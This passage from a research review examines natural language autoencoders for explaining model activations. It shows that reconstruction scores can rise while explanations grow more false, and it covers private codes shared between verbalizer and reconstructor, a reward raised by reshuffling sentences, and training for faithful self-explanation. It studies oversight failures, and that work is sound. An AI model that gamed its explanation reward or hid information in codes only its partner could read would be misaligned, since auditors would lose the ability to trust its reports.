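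For an NLA, the base policy would be the verbalizer after its warm start, and the penalty for drifting from it limits D. But the usual penalty grows slowly for text that the warm-started verbalizer would almost never write, so Laidlaw and colleagues recommend one that grows much faster. Using their bound would also require knowing the correlation between reconstruction and truth among warm-start explanations, which none of the NLA studies below report.

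### A normal start and a false start

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses Claude writes for its warm start. They used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They gave one NLA a normal warm start. For another, they told Claude to write nonsense related to the passage but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. Claude usually still quoted the passage's last word correctly.

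After joint training, Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and graded how true each claim was of the text. The grades allowed partial credit, so the percentages below are average scores.

| Warm start | FVE before joint training | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

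We can treat joint training as the treatment and each run as a trial. The normal run raised the surrogate, FVE, by 0.09 but lowered the truth rate by 13.4 percentage points. The false-start run raised FVE by 0.35 and the truth rate by only 0.6 points. Two runs are far too few to estimate a trial-level R², but they show that FVE can rise while the truth rate falls sharply, and that a much larger rise in FVE can come with almost no improvement in the truth rate.

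We can also consider the choice of warm start as the treatment. Before joint training, FVE would have helped a developer choose, since the normal start was far ahead on both measures. Joint training removed most of the difference in FVE, leaving the two NLAs only 0.02 apart. Most of the relative difference in true claims remained, and one NLA still made about eleven times as many as the other.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false explanations can reconstruct so well, and both could be true. First, the few true parts may be enough, especially the final paragraph, which describes the last word the model read. An NLA whose warm start contained only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, so that a certain kind of false statement indicates a certain kind of text.

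The penalty for drifting may have contributed in the false-start run, because it favours the warm start's wording even when that wording is false. It can't explain the normal run, where it pulled the verbalizer back towards truer text.

Training did remove text that was merely useless. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." It disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into every guess, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations have a length limit, so a phrase that is the same for every activation wastes space, but a false detail that changes with the activation can be useful enough to keep.

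The normal run would be an example of the surrogate paradox if better reconstructions went with truer explanations at the start, but Zhang and Turner didn't test this. Among the paradox's possible causes, the best match is a treatment that directly harms the outcome. Joint training taught the verbalizer to convey more about the activation, but also seems to have taught it to write details regardless of whether they were true.

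### Explanations that become more useful and less reliable

Anthropic's own results look better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed NLAs for three Claude models through training and tested whether a reader could recover known information from the explanations. Scores rose on all five tests, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying passages rose from 83 to 86 percent. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while the quality of the writing declined.

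Separating usefulness from truth removes part of the disagreement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. One of their passages said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation referred to someone's "actual full name" but invented several names, including Kristopher Ellis. A reader who believed it would get the name wrong but correctly learn that the passage gave a person's real name.

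To measure usefulness, Lek and colleagues had a language model answer two-option questions about a passage using only the passage's explanation. This judge typically gave the correct answer a probability of 60 to 67 percent after the warm start, depending on the target model, and 68 to 82 percent late in training. Lek and colleagues also gave the judge the explanation of a similar passage for which the other answer was correct. These mismatched explanations became more misleading during training, which suggests that explanations were becoming more specific to their own passages.

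An index of unreliability rose with FVE over the same training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations come from successive checkpoints of one run per model, and any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate, so each model's results are closer to one trial than to many. The index also counts writing defects as heavily as false or unsupported claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that writing got worse too. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, averaged over the later part of training.

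The size of the target model may explain some of what remains. Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, 83 percent for Gemma-3-12B, and 76 percent for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and Turner point out that the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61) than theirs, but that 64 percent of its claims about themes were true, as were 28 percent of its claims about named entities and 24 percent about details. These figures describe finished NLAs, so they don't show that false claims increase faster in small models. The studies also used different judges and different models to write the warm-start text. A better test would be to train NLAs for a small and a large model from the same family and use the same judge for both.

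Results also depend on the stage of training. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, three with each of four recipes. Scores on all their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating when a book was written and what method the model might have used on a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. The explanations also kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the researchers had trained a model to hide, and at reporting concepts artificially added to the activation.

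Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. For example, an explanation might gain details about the last few words, which could raise its score, and lose a remark about the mathematical method. If each piece of information is treated as a patient, this loosely fits another cause of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and harms the outcome in others.

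One NLA variant shows how training can raise the score in a new way. It received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to reconstruct the last activation. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. Much of the score could therefore come from quotation, although the variant did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most of the auditing tests.

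### Private codes

The clearest evidence that joint training can make false words useful comes from an artificial setting where every fact is known. Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template with five blanks: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He read each activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it could contain the first three facts but not the last two.

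In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass. The NLA wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one word of the explanation at a time. The score depended much more on the two false words than on the true name. Replacing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but replacing "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01.

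A private code of this kind appeared in all five runs, three with this template and two with a template about a marketplace. For the blanks that carried codes, the share of words the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. In the marketplace stories, one code used a blank whose correct value came later in the story than the point where the activation was taken, so the word in that blank couldn't have been based on anything the model had read.

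To test whether the codes were specific to each pair, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The original reconstructor had depended on 53 to 89 percent of the words in the blanks that carried codes. The independent one depended on 8 to 23 percent, but still used the true claims. A reconstructor that was merely weaker should have made less use of the true claims too, so the drop suggests that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor shared a private convention. The result was similar when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently worded descriptions.

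Joint training changes both the explanation and the instrument that scores it, so both can shift to the same new meaning for "market". None of the usual causes of the surrogate paradox describes this well. The closest medical equivalent would be a treatment that recalibrated the blood pressure gauge, which blood pressure drugs can't do.

It is less clear how often private codes occur in NLAs that describe ordinary text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated their explanations, FVE fell slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Paraphrasing gave a similar result. This is good evidence against codes that depend on spelling or word order, but weaker evidence against codes like those in the stories, because a paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" would still put her at the market. Dingeto's verbalizers also had words available for a code because they had to fill every blank, even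 when the activation contained no answer. A verbalizer that writes freely can leave a topic out.

An independent reconstructor is an easy check to run because nobody has to judge whether the explanations are true. Lek and colleagues did something similar for an NLA with a modified reward, described below. Using a reconstructor frozen after the warm start, they scored explanations from 200 steps into training at 0.466 and the original explanations at 0.332. At least some of the improvement therefore didn't depend on a convention developed during joint training. But an explanation can pass this check and still be false, because two independent reconstructors could both learn that a false claim about a king usually means the passage is about a dynasty.

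### Changing the reward

An obvious fix is to reward the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto tried this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with two training methods. Both raised the reward, but a separate audit found no increase in the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction. At the loosest threshold, that share was 4.2 percent before training, and 4.6 and 4.2 percent after training with the two methods. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted without improving the claims.

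Dingeto's repair failed in a different way. It trained the small target models to bring their activations closer to the reconstructions, which increased agreement partly by deleting whatever the reconstructor couldn't recover. Newly fitted probes could no longer read facts that the activations had contained, although the models predicted text as well as before. No cause of the surrogate paradox fits here either, since the training raised agreement by changing the activations that the explanation was supposed to describe.

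Bazzani and Mossing got better results by rewarding true claims. During the last 50 steps of training, a language model graded the explanations for accuracy by comparing them with the passage and several possible continuations. False claims became less common, and performance on other tests fell meaningfully only in detecting artificially added concepts.

The explanations became vague when false claims were penalised throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the longer penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but tells the reader less. The share of true claims is therefore also a surrogate, and a verbalizer can raise it by making fewer specific claims.

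Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. An ordinary reconstructor must produce a single vector, so its best guess depends on the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The explanation therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's guess, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

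The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the explanation "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The table shows the results for finished NLAs.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Passages classified correctly, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
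|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The improvement appears on all three models, with little or no loss of accuracy on this task. But most claims are still unsupported or contradicted, which isn't surprising, because the new reward doesn't compare the explanation with the passage either. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the improvement to the reward alone, because there were differences in how they ran the models.

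### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's preferred remedy, RECAP, trains the target model and leaves the explainer's reward unchanged. The developer chooses some content in advance, such as the name in a story. During training, small linear predictors read that content from the target's activations, and RECAP adds their errors to the target's loss. The target therefore learns to keep the content in a form that a linear probe can read. Because the predictions have to match facts about the text, the target can't reduce these errors by discarding information.

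This worked almost perfectly on the artificial stories. Independently fitted probes recovered the chosen content every time, and text prediction barely worsened. New NLAs trained on these models produced correct descriptions of the content nearly 100 percent of the time, and none of the five runs produced private codes.

The results were less complete for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a readable record in its activations of which ones had appeared recently. In the table, probe accuracy is the chance that a new probe ranks an activation where a word is present above one where it is absent, so guessing gives 0.5.

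| | Ordinary training | Readability training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the NLA that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Words stated by the NLA that affect the reconstruction | 48% | 78% |

The NLA became much more truthful, but the share of its words that affected the reconstruction was still 33 percentage points higher than the share that were true, compared with 42 points under ordinary training. Some false words therefore still helped the reconstructor. A probe was also a better guide to the chosen words than the NLA's text, so an auditor could use the probe to check the NLA's claims about those words.

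With 64 words kept readable, the average probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 1 percent, a change that Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it fell by 13 to 18 percent. The benefit faded when training continued without the predictors. Probe accuracy fell from above 0.98 to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and was close to the ordinary model's after 2,000. Applying the predictors at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit.

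A more serious limit is that someone must decide in advance what an auditor will need to read. The method gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set. The method also shows only that the information is stored. In one test, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the readable content may play little part in how the model reaches an answer.

### High similarity without the same function

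Activation similarity can fail under optimisation even when no explanation is involved. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. The optimised numbers reached a CKA score close to 1, but a classifier identified which task the animal was doing less accurately from them than from the real recordings.

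CKA allows this because it gives so much weight to the directions that vary most. The two networks in the earlier example agreed on language but not on lying, yet their CKA score was 0.9999. Their score on an angular version of the Procrustes measure, which also runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.91. Cloos and colleagues found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score on the recordings they tested, but a high CKA score constrained the Procrustes score much less. Procrustes is therefore the safer target. But no single Procrustes threshold was safe, because the score needed to capture the task was about 0.5 on one set of recordings and above 0.8 on another.

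Rotation creates a separate problem. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a fitted map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating the map's output leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins the stitched network's performance, because the later layers were trained on the original coordinates. Some maps that worked well also had much lower CKA scores. A developer who fitted an explainer's input projection by maximising CKA could therefore get a perfect score but an explainer that can't read the vectors.

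These failures fit the remaining cause of the surrogate paradox fairly well: the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause. Two networks trained on the same task often have similar activations and similar abilities because of their shared training. Adjusting random numbers until they resemble the activations produces the similarity without the training that normally causes it. This isn't a full case of the paradox, because the random numbers had no abilities that the adjustment could reduce.

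### Training on a test of faithfulness

A developer could train on a test of faithfulness instead of an agreement score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* does this with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers insert either random words or a remark revealing the user's opinion into a prompt. The reward comes from a correlation metric called Phi-CCT, which is high when the model mentions insertions that changed its answer and leaves out those that didn't.

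Phi-CCT rose from near zero to up to 0.664 on the kind of question used in training, and reached 0.691 on questions from other datasets. The researchers also examined the models' behaviour to rule out reward gaming. The improvement is larger and more direct than any found in the NLA studies, partly because the test changes the input and checks the explanation against the result.

The improvement transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random adverbs got somewhat better at disclosing the influence of the user's opinion, but training on user opinions didn't help with adverbs, and Qwen showed no transfer either way. The researchers can't yet explain the difference. As with Sun and colleagues' attempts to train on faithfulness measures, success on one test doesn't establish success on another. A model that has learned to report inserted words may still omit a patient's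 age from its explanation when age determined its answer.
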